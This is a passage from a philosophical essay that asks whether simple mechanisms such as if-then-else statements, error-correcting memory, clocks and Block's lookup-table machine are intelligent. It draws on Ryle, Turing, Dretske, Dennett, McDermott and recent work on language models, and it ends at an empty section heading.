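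Kant drew a similar contrast in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Everything in nature works according to laws, he wrote, but only a rational being can act according to its *representation* of laws. A stone falls without any idea of gravity, whereas a person may keep a promise because she accepts the principle that people should keep their promises. Kant was explaining what a will is, not defining intelligence, but his contrast seems to exclude Greer's rock for much the same reason as Quine's does.

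The if-then-else statement meets these standards surprisingly well. The cash machine's memory contains the rule, and the processor fetches it and acts accordingly, so the rule is more than an observer's description of the machine. Suppose that one programmer writes "if the number matches, pay out; otherwise return the card", and another writes "if the number differs, return the card; otherwise pay out". The two machines behave alike, as the Danish boys do, but a different instruction guides each of them. An engineer can easily find out which by reading the code. Quine complained that there was no comparable evidence for the unconscious rules of grammar that Noam Chomsky attributed to native speakers. Most philosophers think that Chomsky answered him, although King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, argues that he did not.

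Quine also holds that a rule guides only someone who knows it and can state it. A program can print its own code, so stating the rule is not much of an obstacle. Whether the program *knows* its rule is harder to say, and anyone who already thinks the program is intelligent will probably say that it does.

Ryle attacks what he calls the intellectualist legend, the theory that to act intelligently is to consult a rule and then carry it out. A processor that fetches an instruction and executes it does almost exactly this. But Ryle points out that people can consult rules stupidly. A man who sees someone drowning has to think of a relevant principle, not a recipe or a rule of logic. If he needs a second rule to pick the right one, he needs a third to pick the second, and so on, so he never acts. Accepting a rule also doesn't ensure that someone can apply it well, since a soldier does not become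 a shrewd general merely by agreeing with Clausewitz's principles.

This regress stops at once in the cash machine, because the programmer has already chosen the rule and the circuits carry it out the same way every time. The machine therefore can't be clever or stupid in choosing the rule or in carrying it out, as a person could.

The bank's specification is a further criterion, which the statement does not apply. If the programmer has typed "differs" instead of "matches", the comparison still runs smoothly, and the statement cannot detect the mistake. An ordinary clock cannot detect its errors either, because it has no means of comparing its hands with the time. When all goes well, the statement *applies* its code and *satisfies* its specification, whereas Ryle's skilled person is trying to get things right.

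### Memory that corrects its own errors

Some hardware does check its own results. Electrical disturbances and radiation occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory, turning a stored 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Many servers therefore use error-correcting memory, which typically stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data. It can repair any single flipped bit in such a group and detect any two.

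The method goes back to the mathematician Richard Hamming, and a version with four data bits and three check bits shows how it works. Number the positions from 1 to 7. The check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4, and the data in the others. Each check bit belongs to a group of four positions, and the memory chooses its value so that the group contains an even number of 1s. Suppose that the data are 1, 0, 1, 1, and that the bit in position 6 later flips:

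| Check bit | Positions in its group | Bits as stored | Bits after the flip | Still even? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | No |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | No |

The checks numbered 2 and 4 fail, and 2 + 4 = 6, which is the position of the error. The circuit flips that bit back. This works for every position because each belongs to a different combination of groups.

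With r check bits there are 2ʳ possible patterns of passed and failed checks. The memory needs one pattern for "no error" and one for each position, so for m data bits it needs

2ʳ ≥ m + r + 1.

Six check bits are too few for 64 data bits because they give only 64 patterns. Seven give 128, more than the 72 needed. The eighth check bit covers the whole word and shows whether an odd or even number of bits have flipped, so the circuit doesn't treat two errors as one.

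This memory detects and corrects lapses, which is the first thing Ryle says a skilful person does. Unlike the clock, it also contains a standard (an even number of 1s) and compares its contents with that standard. Yet hardly anyone who denies that a clock is intelligent would call the memory intelligent. So either correcting lapses is too weak a mark of intelligence, or it counts only alongside the other marks.

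Ryle's text supports the second answer. He joins his marks with "and", and he writes that no single sign shows that a man knows how to shoot, although a modest assortment of different performances will usually be enough. The memory has no such assortment, since its millionth correction is exactly like its first. If three bits flip at once, the failed checks may point to a fourth, correct bit, and the circuit will flip that one too. It will repeat this error whenever the same three bits flip, however much damage it causes.

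But it is easy to add another mark. Some servers count the corrected errors in each region of memory and stop using a region that produces too many, so their later performance depends on their earlier performance, again by a fixed rule. An engineer could presumably go on to add a small mechanism for every item on Ryle's list, and the result would still be far from a marksman because it would lack his range. Each mechanism would give the memory only one more track, and the tracks could still be counted. A marksman copes with gusts, moving targets, unfamiliar rifles and his neighbour's questions without anyone having had to list these beforehand.

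So in Ryle's account, intelligence seems to depend mostly on being prepared for variable calls. This is a matter of degree, unlike the contrast between satisfying criteria and applying them. A program with a million branches can handle a wider range of calls than a statement with two, and Ryle does not say how wide the range must be for intelligence.

### A difference of category

Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, would object to this search for a missing part. On their reading, Ryle rejects every attempt to explain intelligent action as unintelligent behaviour with something added. An ornithologist who says that a bird is migrating, and not just flying south, is saying more about the same flight, not reporting a second event alongside it. Similarly, a clown who trips on purpose may move exactly as a clumsy man does, but his tripping is a single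 skilful act, not a trip accompanied by secret thinking about it.

Bäckström and Gustafsson take the difference between skill and automatic behaviour to be one of *category*, in Ryle's sense that different things make sense to say about each. Calling a stone a great cook, they write, is absurd rather than false. We can ask the clown when he learned to trip like that, who taught him and whether it was difficult. If he answered that he never had to learn and could do it the first time he tried, he would be a prodigy, but his tripping would still be a skill. The same questions make no sense about a purely automatic reaction such as a blink.

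If an if-then-else statement belongs with the blink, calling it stupid is as absurd as calling it clever. This fits what most people would say about cash machines better than Greer's view, which leaves no room for things that are neither stupid nor clever. Ryle made a related point in a later essay, "A Rational Animal". He argued that human beings are peculiar in being able to fail at certain things as well as succeed at them, while other animals cannot even fail. Similarly, a doorknob is not bad at chess, because it cannot play.

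The reading also explains why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* can deny that Ryle was a behaviourist, although many philosophers remember him as one. Ryle looks beyond the single performance to the person's abilities, not to a hidden event in the head. He also does not think that intelligence can be built out of mere movements, however many there are.

However, the category is of little use for deciding doubtful cases. Bäckström and Gustafsson admit that their account is circular. They explain skill by learning, but only the kind of learning that develops a pupil's judgement, because in a looser sense even the seal has learned its tricks. They consider the circle harmless, since they want to show how these concepts depend on one another, not reduce them to something simpler. But someone who is unsure whether a machine has judgement will be equally unsure whether it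 can learn in the narrow sense. People already ask how a chess program learned an opening without finding the question absurd. Ryle himself was discussing terms that suit only human beings, and Greer could fairly reply that this builds in the human standard he wants to remove.

### The clock that goes to Australia

Even if the clock's behaviour is intelligent in some sense, the objection about credit still applies, because the intelligence may not be the clock's own.

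Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook on artificial intelligence, treat a clock as a very simple agent. An agent is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. A clock perceives nothing, but it nearly always does the right thing, which is to move its hands. If its owner flies from California to Australia, the right thing would be to go back six hours. Nobody blames the clock for failing to do so, because it cannot perceive the journey. (One of the two admits that he still gets a small thrill when his computer resets itself for daylight saving time.)

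Suppose that the manufacturer knew about the trip in advance and built in a mechanism to turn the hands back at the right moment. The clock would behave successfully, but Russell and Norvig write that the intelligence "seems to belong to the clock's designer". The philosopher Ned Block had made much the same point in 1981 about an imagined machine whose programmers had stored all its answers.

In Russell and Norvig's terms, the clock lacks *autonomy*. A system is autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. Russell and Norvig say that an agent has no autonomy at all if it records everything it perceives and uses that record to look up the right action in a ready-made table, because the designer has worked out every response beforehand. Experience must therefore change how a system responds, not just select one of the responses it already has. By this standard,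 the cash machine's if-then-else statement has no autonomy either, even though the number the customer types determines what the machine does.

They do not require an agent to be fully autonomous from the start. An agent with no built-in knowledge would at first have to act at random, and evolution gives animals enough reflexes to survive until they can learn for themselves.

The example is persuasive, but perhaps not because of the designer. If the owner cancels the trip, the hands still go back six hours, and the clock is then wrong in California. A clock with a satellite receiver would show the right time whether or not the owner travelled, because it responds to where it is rather than to a date. This second clock seems a little more intelligent, but the designer's share of the credit does not explain why, since the same manufacturer could have designed both clocks and the second probably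 took more ingenuity.

Giving a designer credit need not reduce the credit due to the machine. A good teacher deserves some of the credit when a pupil solves an equation, but the pupil can still solve the whole equation.

### Lovelace's objection

The idea that a machine's achievements belong to its programmer is about as old as the idea of a programmable computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

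Turing gave several replies to Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. The machines Lovelace knew about gave her no reason to expect originality, but that does not show that no machine could have it. People may not be very original either. Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work had not simply grown out of what he was taught. He answered the complaint that machines never surprise anyone by saying that they often surprised him, usually because he had done his calculations in a hurry. He thought that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences, but a programmer can know every rule in a program without knowing what will happen when it runs.

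The argument that programs can surprise their designers is a good defense of long programs, but it doesn't apply to a single if-then-else statement, whose author can immediately see every consequence. Turing also noticed that a critic might credit the surprise to the person who feels it rather than to the machine.

Later in the paper, Turing describes machines to which Lovelace's remark applies much less well. He suggests building something like a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. The teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside. Turing adds that intelligent behaviour presumably departs slightly from the completely disciplined behaviour of ordinary computation, though not so far as to become random or get stuck in pointless loops. An if-then-else statement does not depart from that disciplined behaviour at all. So although Turing defended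 the possibility of thinking machines, he seems to agree with Lovelace about machines that only carry out a fixed instruction.

### Why learning might matter

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave a more exact reason for thinking that learning makes a difference. It rests on his distinction between two kinds of cause, summarised in *The Nature of Consciousness*. A *triggering* cause explains why something happens now, and a *structuring* cause explains why the trigger has that effect in this system. When a cash machine returns a card, the triggering cause is the customer typing the wrong number, and the structuring cause is a programmer having written the if-then-else statement.

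Suppose the machine stores a 1 whenever the number is wrong, and this 1 makes it return the card. The 1 means "wrong number", but the circuits respond only to its voltage and would respond in the same way if it meant something else. Its meaning helps to explain the machine's behaviour only through the programmer, who connected the 1 to the card slot because she knew what it would indicate. Dretske (1986) argues in *Minds, Machines and Meaning* that symbols have to be relevant to the thing that manipulates them, and he therefore denies that computers deal with numerical information in the true sense.

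Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, shows with an example that such meanings can depend entirely on the users. An American drinks machine goes into a certain state when it accepts a quarter. Somebody moves it to Panama, whose quarter-balboa coins, if minted between 1966 and 1984, have the same size, weight and metal as American quarters. If the new owners chose the machine to detect quarter-balboas, the same state now means "quarter-balboa" and an American quarter counts as a false coin, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

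A cat, by contrast, can learn to come when it hears a tin opener. The sound has no particular effect at first, but after food has followed it a few times, the brain state that responds to the sound begins to send the cat to the kitchen. The structuring cause is in the cat's own life, since the state came to control its movements *because* it indicated food. On Dretske's view, this is how an inner state can cause behaviour because of what it means to the system itself, without a designer setting up the connection.

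This argument does not rule out all intelligent machines. In a letter that Dennett quotes, Dretske accepts that people could create an artefact that later acquired such meanings, but not one that had them at the moment of its creation. In *Can intelligence be artificial?*, Dretske (1993) again assumed that a state can govern behaviour because of its content only if the system acquired the state through suitable interaction with its environment.

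*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) questions this assumption. A system may acquire a new state that represents something, or a state it already has may begin to represent something. An engineer could therefore give a machine states that mean nothing in the factory but acquire predictable meanings once it starts work. Such a machine could have most of its structure built in and still have much of what Dretske wanted.

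Dennett reports two objections by Jerry Fodor to Dretske's theory. First, the theory needs a learning period that fixes what a state means, followed by a period in which the state can be mistaken. Nothing marks where learning ends, so any line between the periods looks arbitrary. Second, the theory leaves no room for inborn states with a meaning of their own, yet a newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest before it has learned anything. Dretske accepted this consequence and denied that there are any innate concepts or beliefs.

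The consequence is harder to accept when a robot's memory is copied. Suppose that a robot learns from experience to avoid stairs, and its manufacturer copies the contents of its memory into a thousand new robots. They all avoid stairs, even ones that no robot has seen before, and they can all keep learning. Only in the first robot did an inner state come to control movement because of what it indicated. Dretske could say that the states of the other robots do not yet mean anything *to them*. Even if he is right about meaning, it would be strange to call the first robot intelligent but not the thousand others, which can do everything it can.

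### Behaviour that evolution builds in

The cuckoo has no designer, so if the credit for built-in behaviour always belongs to a designer, nobody gets the credit for what the cuckoo does. Dennett makes a related argument about purposes. He imagines someone who wants to sleep until 2401 and builds a robot to protect his capsule. The robot must find energy, avoid danger and make alliances with other robots without his help. If the robot's purposes are really only its builder's, Dennett argues, then human purposes are really only those of genes, since natural selection built human bodies as machines for preserving genes. Yet genes are not intelligent and natural selection has no foresight, so neither can be given the credit that a designer would get.

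One could conclude that built-in behaviour is never intelligent, whatever its source. Russell and Norvig illustrate the limits of such behaviour with the dung beetle, which digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Evolution has built in the assumption that the ball will still be there, and the behaviour fails when that assumption is false.

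The digger wasp *Sphex* is a more famous case. It brings a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the version that philosophers and cognitive scientists know, the experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems thoughtful but is mechanical, and Dennett used the story for thirty years.

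Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the wasp anecdote back to its origin and found that later retellings had left out half of the evidence. The French naturalist Henri Fabre published the experiment in 1879. One wasp was still repeating its inspection when he gave up after forty attempts. But when he tried a different colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test with another species, and their wasp stopped inspecting after they had moved its prey four times on one day and seven times on another. A popular science book of 1931 told Fabre's story and mentioned the Peckhams' result right after it. The engineer Dean Wooldridge listed this book among his references, but when he retold the story in 1963 he left out the Peckhams and Fabre's name, and cognitive scientists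 then took the story from him.

Later studies also had mixed results. Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps as part of a five-year study published in 1985. She moved each wasp's prey to fifteen different places, between 2 and 8 centimetres from the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection all fifteen times, ten broke the routine and pulled the prey in, five gave up the search, and four did not finish for other reasons.

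Some of the repetition may also be useful. Walter Teschner noticed that certain wasps turn round inside the burrow so that they can come out head first and seize the prey. The seemingly pointless inspection is partly a way of turning round. He also watched a wasp on a steep slope whose caterpillar slid away six times. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, held it with her legs while she turned, and got it in. In another species, a wasp supplies several nests over several days. She visits a nest in the morning without prey, and what she finds there affects how many caterpillars she brings, even on the following day.

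Keijzer's history is also a reason to be careful with the dung beetle story, which Russell and Norvig tell without any numbers. It bears on the question of credit as well. Natural selection equally shaped the wasps that repeated the routine fifteen times and those that abandoned it after four, so their origin cannot explain why the second group seems more intelligent. Ryle's marks do account for the difference, because the second group's earlier attempts changed what they did next.

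### Where a capacity came from

A person can have an ability regardless of where it came from. Bäckström and Gustafsson's born clown is as funny as one who rehearsed for years, and nobody would decide he had no skill on learning that he had never practised. Ryle wrote that sensible actions differ from silly ones in "their procedure" and not in "their parentage". He meant that an earlier act of planning does not make an action intelligent, but the principle seems to apply equally to an earlier act of design. Applying it to design is in tension with Ryle's remark that the credit for the clock belongs to the person responsible for it.

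The source of an ability still matters as evidence. Ryle describes two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, one by working it out and the other by rote while thinking about cricket. If a teacher discovers that someone gave the second boy the answer, she stops assuming that he could solve other problems. She could have learned the same thing about his ability by giving him a problem with different numbers. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly discounts what a system's developers put into it when he measures its intelligence.

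An if-then-else statement leaves nothing to find out in this way. A machine running it can compare two numbers and select one of two actions. This ability belongs to the machine even though a programmer put it there, because the machine checks the customer's number without her involvement. But she can do a great deal that the statement cannot, such as explain why a wrong number should stop a payment, notice that she has typed "differs" instead of "matches", and think of another way to identify a customer who is unable to type. The serious objection to calling the statement intelligent is that it can do so little, which would be just as true if nobody had written it. A designer could try to meet that objection by storing more and more responses in advance.

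## Would a memory that stored every right answer be intelligent?

A designer who kept adding stored responses would end up with a *lookup table*, which pairs each possible input with a stored output. A printed multiplication table is a small example. The hardest case for Greer is a table so large that it contains a good reply to anything anyone might say. Its range would match a person's, so nobody could object that it does too little, as they can with the if-then-else statement.

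Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", described such a machine in a 1956 passage that Jack Copeland quotes in his introduction to Turing's paper. They took Turing to be defining thinking as the ability to deceive a questioner for a reasonable time. They objected that one could in principle give a machine "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible input stimuli" and have it look up each reply in a kind of dictionary. With a suitable dictionary, the machine would satisfy the definition, but few people would say it was thinking. Shannon and McCarthy concluded that a definition of thinking must consider how a machine arrives at its responses.

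The entries in the dictionary have to be whole conversations, because the right reply to a sentence depends on what came before it. Suppose a questioner mentions that she comes from Leeds, and ten minutes later asks the machine where she comes from. The machine replies "Leeds" without having made a note of the town, because its makers stored one continuation for conversations in which she says "Leeds", another for those in which she says "York", and so on for every town she could have named.

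### The definition that Block attacks

Ned Block works out the objection in full in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He first repairs the definition he wants to refute, so that his machine will count against the best version of it.

The crudest version is that a system is intelligent if it passes the Turing test. This makes the test infallible, so a machine that passed by luck would count as intelligent and one that failed because of a blown fuse would not. A better version requires a *disposition* to pass, which a system can have even if nobody tests it.

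Relying on a judge is also a problem, because judges might reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style, and they are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by spotting key words. If someone mentioned her father, it might ask what else came to mind when she thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore drops the judge and supposes, for the sake of argument, that somebody has found an acceptable definition of a "sensible" reply, though he doubts that anyone could.

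Finally, he replaces dispositions with *capacities*. An intelligent person who is paralysed, or who is pretending to be stupid, has no disposition to reply sensibly. She still has the capacity, because she would reply sensibly if her body worked or if she wanted to. Roughly, a disposition consists of conditionals of the form "if input i occurs, output o follows", while a capacity also mentions an internal state s:

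if s and i both occur, then o follows.

The repaired definition is that conversational intelligence is the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks.

This definition survives the usual objections to behaviourism, many of which involve perfect actors. An actor could imitate pain perfectly without feeling any, so behaving as if in pain is not sufficient for pain. But it is hard to see how anything could imitate intelligence perfectly without being intelligent, and Block offers his machine as an example of something that does.

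### The machine and the argument

Consider every string of sentences that someone could type within an hour. There are finitely many, because there are only so many words and nobody types infinitely fast. A large and clever team goes through them and keeps those in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To make the replies convincing, the team might give the ones that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The machine then works as follows:

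1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence.
5. They continue in this way until the hour is up.

In another version, the team stores a single tree with one reply to each possible remark, and the machine follows its branches. Each fork has the form "if she types this, print that", so the machine is Greer's if-then-else statement repeated an enormous number of times.

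Block's argument has two premises:

1. The machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone could type in an hour.
2. The machine has no more intelligence than a device that plays back recordings. (He writes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster".)

Therefore the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence.

He also concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it, a view he calls *psychologism*. Two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet only one might be intelligent.

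Psychologism requires only that some ways of producing behaviour do not count as intelligent, not that every intelligent being work like a human one. People might trade with Martians for years and enjoy their films, then discover that Martian minds work on quite different principles from ours. Block thinks it would be chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians had never been intelligent.

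The argument extends to behaviour other than typing. Suppose a Martian's eyes send its brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures of a given size, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. A team could in principle store a suitable movement for each sequence, and do the same for the other senses. The resulting robot would act as sensibly as a person in every situation, but only by looking up what to do. The argument therefore applies to Proposition 1, which covers all behaviour.

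### The table as a conversationalist

The table does exactly what its model requires, so it counts as intelligent under the conformity definition. Greer could add, as he does for other memory devices, that it is intelligent only at retrieval.

This works for an ordinary memory chip because the chip does nothing else well. It also works for his random-word machine, which produces random words very well but cannot hold a conversation. But the table can hold a conversation, so it satisfies the model "converse sensibly for an hour" as completely as it satisfies "return the stored line". It does both by retrieval, and Proposition 1 gives no reason to judge it by one model rather than the other.

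Greer's scale of higher and lower intelligence does not help either. He ranks human beings highly because their model is more complicated, but the table and Aunt Bertha can share the model "converse sensibly". The table would even follow it more reliably, since, as Block points out, people in a long test would misread sentences, get bored and let their attention wander.

Greer could include the process in the model and require a conversationalist to work out its replies, since he allows that behaviour can be internal. But somebody would then have to explain which processes intelligence requires, and that explanation would give the account of intelligence that Proposition 1 was supposed to give. It would also be odd to require the table to work out its replies when Greer lets a memory chip qualify by copying and repeating.

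His simplest option is to accept that the table is an intelligent conversationalist. This is consistent, but it is a bad option if there is good reason to believe that the table is not intelligent.

### Judging so strange a machine

Block has little theory to support his second premise. He thinks the machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, which may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and he wishes he could say more. He compares himself to someone who hears a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive. That person can reject the definition without being able to give a better one.

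But people are familiar with paper clips, and nobody has seen anything like this table. Block admits that intuitions about strange machines are easy to manipulate. He had earlier described a robot controlled by an army of people and argued that it had no mind. William Lycan replied that if you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's brain, you would see only molecules bouncing about, and it might seem just as absurd that these were part of an experience. Block responds by looking for the source of each intuition. He believes the intuition about the table comes from its extremely simple processing, which is a real feature of the machine and not an illusion of scale.

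He also gives the more ordinary example of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves in his game against the other, a trick he read about in a comic book. Block uses the example to show that good performance can mislead us about intelligence in the ordinary sense of the word. It does show this, but it doesn't establish his premise. Once we know about the trick, the games are no longer evidence that Jones is clever, but they are not evidence that he is stupid. Similarly, the table's good replies might be no evidence of intelligence, but showing that the table has none takes a further argument.

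The computer scientist Drew McDermott thinks that people picture a clerk who looks up answers without understanding them, and then wrongly attribute the clerk's ignorance to the machine. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, for instance, compare the machine to someone who can find square roots only in a book of tables, and who therefore doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies that a computer is no more like a person looking something up than it is like a person following instructions. He grants that the search program is trivial, but thinks we should compare a person with the whole table. This is a fair criticism of the clerk comparison, but it supports calling the table intelligent only if the table as a whole does more than hold the answers.

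### Where the answers came from

As Block says, any intelligence in these conversations belongs to the people who wrote the table. If the machine makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun as a reply to that very conversation. But he denies that this is true of every machine. If engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, they would not have thought of its puns, and the intelligence would belong to the machine.

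Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, asks a similar question about the consciousness of a "giant lookup table" (GLUT). He argues that a table that gives the same answers about its inner life as a person would is wildly improbable, so we should ask how it came to exist. If someone computed it from a description of a human brain, it is like a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness because there is a conscious person on the other end. If it was picked from an enormous bin of random tables, we should look for the consciousness in whatever picked it, since that had to recognise a humanlike table. If a philosopher insists that the choice was pure luck, Yudkowsky answers that the improbability comes from the philosopher, who has simply stipulated it. Even so, he thinks that a table chosen by pure luck would not be conscious.

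Block takes the same view of intelligence, holding that a table produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as one written by a team. The team's work therefore explains why the table seems intelligent, but not why it lacks intelligence. This fits the general conclusion about designers, that the origin of an ability does not determine who has it. Nor can the accidental table's apparent intelligence be assigned to someone else, because there is no team and nobody on the other end of the phone. Anyone who believes that sensible conversation always requires intelligence must either attribute intelligence to the table or accept that luck can produce such conversation without it.

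### Turning an intelligent program into a table

McDermott argues that one could turn an intelligent program into a table by steps that never remove its intelligence. He first requires the table to be exhaustive, without labour-saving tricks such as a slot for storing the questioner's name, because a program with enough tricks is no longer a table.

McDermott also rules out having a team write the machine's answers. If an actor secretly answers the judge's questions, the test is rigged, because the judge is talking to the actor. If many actors each record a reply to one remark the judge might make next, and the machine plays the appropriate recording, the judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The actors could stay two remarks ahead, then three, until they had recorded every possible conversation before the test began. McDermott finds no point in this series at which the machine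 stops being a delayed telephone line. Block, however, distinguishes his machine from a two-way radio because the programmers never hear the judge's questions.

McDermott's alternative assumes that there could be a computational model of Aunt Bertha's mind, and that it would be as intelligent as she is, even if it were not conscious. This program repeats a loop in which it reads a remark, replies in the light of its stored beliefs, and updates those beliefs. A *compiler*, which is software that translates programs into a form that computers can run, often rewrites loops to make them faster without changing their results. A program that adds two digits can serve as a miniature example:

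| Version | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Original | Read two digits. Add them and print the sum. |
| With a branch for each input | Read two digits. If they are 3 and 4, add 3 and 4 and print the sum. If they are 3 and 5, add 3 and 5 and print the sum. And so on for all 100 pairs. |
| With the sums worked out | Read two digits. If they are 3 and 4, print 7. If they are 3 and 5, print 8. And so on for all 100 pairs. |

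Each branch deals with only one pair of digits, so the compiler can take the last step without waiting for further input.

McDermott does the same with Aunt Bertha. The compiler adds a branch for every remark the judge could make, works out her reply and her new beliefs in each branch, and replaces that computation with an instruction to print the reply. It repeats this for each later remark until it has covered the whole test, which lasts only an hour. If the program needs random numbers, the compiler draws them in advance. By the end, the program no longer needs to store any beliefs, since the branches reflect every effect those beliefs could have on its replies. The result is a huge list of if-then-else statements, equivalent to Block's table. McDermott asks when the program stopped being intelligent, given that its abilities never changed. He can find no plausible point, and concludes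 that nobody can simply dismiss the possibility that the table is intelligent.

Small steps can still add up to a large difference, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. The adding program suggests what might have been lost along the way. The original adds whenever someone types two digits, but the final version never adds, because the compiler did all the sums beforehand. Similarly, the compiler has to run the model of Aunt Bertha in every branch to find out what she would say. If the model thinks when it replies to a real judge, it presumably also thinks when it replies to the compiler's imaginary ones. Yudkowsky remarks that computing such a table from a brain would create vast numbers of human beings. So all the thinking may have happened before the test, with the table only replaying the results.

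This is awkward for McDermott, because he does not allow actors to perform all the conversations in advance, and running a simulated aunt countless times seems to amount to the same thing. He calls the transformations "perfectly mindless". The rules for rewriting the program may be mindless, but the compiler has to work out reactions that are supposed to be those of an intelligent mind.

His argument does show that Block needs to be careful about what he calls unintelligent. Any program that runs for a limited time can pass through only finitely many states, so a finite tree of remarks and replies can describe even an intelligent program. The existence of such a tree therefore doesn't prove that a program is unintelligent. If the table is unintelligent, it must be because of how it gets from one point in the tree to the next.

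### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

The table would not fit into the visible universe, and according to *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), physical limits mean that a memorising machine could pass a Turing test lasting only a few seconds. Copeland uses this kind of point to defend Turing. In his view, Shannon and McCarthy show only that an unthinking machine passes the test in some possible world. Turing, he says, needed to claim only that whatever passes in the actual world thinks. Similarly, a smoke alarm can be a reliable sign of fire even though one can imagine a world in which it isn't.

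A definition has to meet a higher standard. As Copeland says, if "bachelor" means an unmarried man of marriageable age, then every such man is a bachelor in every possible world. Block argues that if the definition is a claim about the concept of intelligence, a single conceivable counterexample refutes it. Greer was giving a definition and Turing was not, so only Turing can escape the objection this way.

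Greer might reply that Proposition 1 is a practical measure and not an analysis of the concept. But the same question arises for small tables that can actually be built. Noughts and crosses has a few thousand positions, and a cheap chip can store a good move for each, so that it never loses. This chip is a perfectly intelligent player according to Proposition 1. Greer would presumably accept that, but anyone who doesn't has a counterexample to Proposition 1.

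Another objection is that Block's table works only because the test has a fixed length. If the interrogator continues into the sixty-first minute, the table contains no reply. One could therefore define intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly for any length of time. Block answers that people lack this capacity too, since nobody would survive a test that lasted five hundred years. Setting death aside, one might say that people could converse forever if their language mechanisms had unlimited memory and their attention never wandered. But this is a claim about what goes on inside people, so anyone who makes it accepts that internal processes matter.

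### Language models as lookup tables

Philosophers now discuss Block's machine, which they call "Blockhead", in connection with language models, programs that learn from large amounts of writing to predict the next piece of a text. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, worry that a model may do well in an exam because the questions and answers were in its training data. Neural networks can memorise random labels for millions of items, where there is no principle to learn. Millière and Buckner propose to treat Blockhead as a null hypothesis to be refuted by evidence, and argue that models do more than Blockhead because they can combine patterns flexibly into new outputs. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, warn against inferring too much from failures. A model that can count may still miscount the letters in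 "strawberry" because it receives the word in chunks.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, reviews experiments that test models on inputs they have not seen. In one, researchers trained a model on the moves of the board game Othello without telling it the rules. When they left a quarter of the game tree out of the training data, 99.98% of its moves were still legal, against 99.99% for the best model trained on ordinary data. Such tests can count against memorisation only because the training data have gaps. They could not detect Block's table, because it has an entry for everything. Yetman considers the tests strongly suggestive but not conclusive. Some critics reply that a model could be a looser kind of table, which groups similar inputs and so translates the unfamiliar word "kitty" in the same way as "kitten". Yetman answers that a system which groups words by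 shared features must already represent those features, which is more than storing a list of answers.

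## Does it matter whether answers are stored or computed from a short rule?

A calculator could find square roots by looking them up. Russell and Norvig print the first few rows of a table of square roots, to 15 decimal places, beside a program of a few lines that gives the same answers by Newton's method. To find the square root of x, the program starts with the guess z = 1 and repeatedly replaces z with

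z − (z² − x) / (2z)

until z² is within 10⁻¹⁵ of x. For x = 2, the guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.4167, 1.414216 and so on, and after five corrections the answer is right to more than 15 places. A table that covered every ten-digit number would need about ten billion entries. The program stays the same length however many different numbers people type.

Proposition 1 treats the table and the program alike, because both give the right roots. But a table quickly becomes impossible as the task grows. Russell and Norvig estimate that a table for playing chess would need about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, or roughly 10¹⁵⁴, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Filling in the table would take its designer a very long time, and a machine that tried to learn the entries would never finish. Russell and Norvig add that one has to understand why a system that reasons can do better, not just declare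 that a table can't be intelligent.

### Adding by the book

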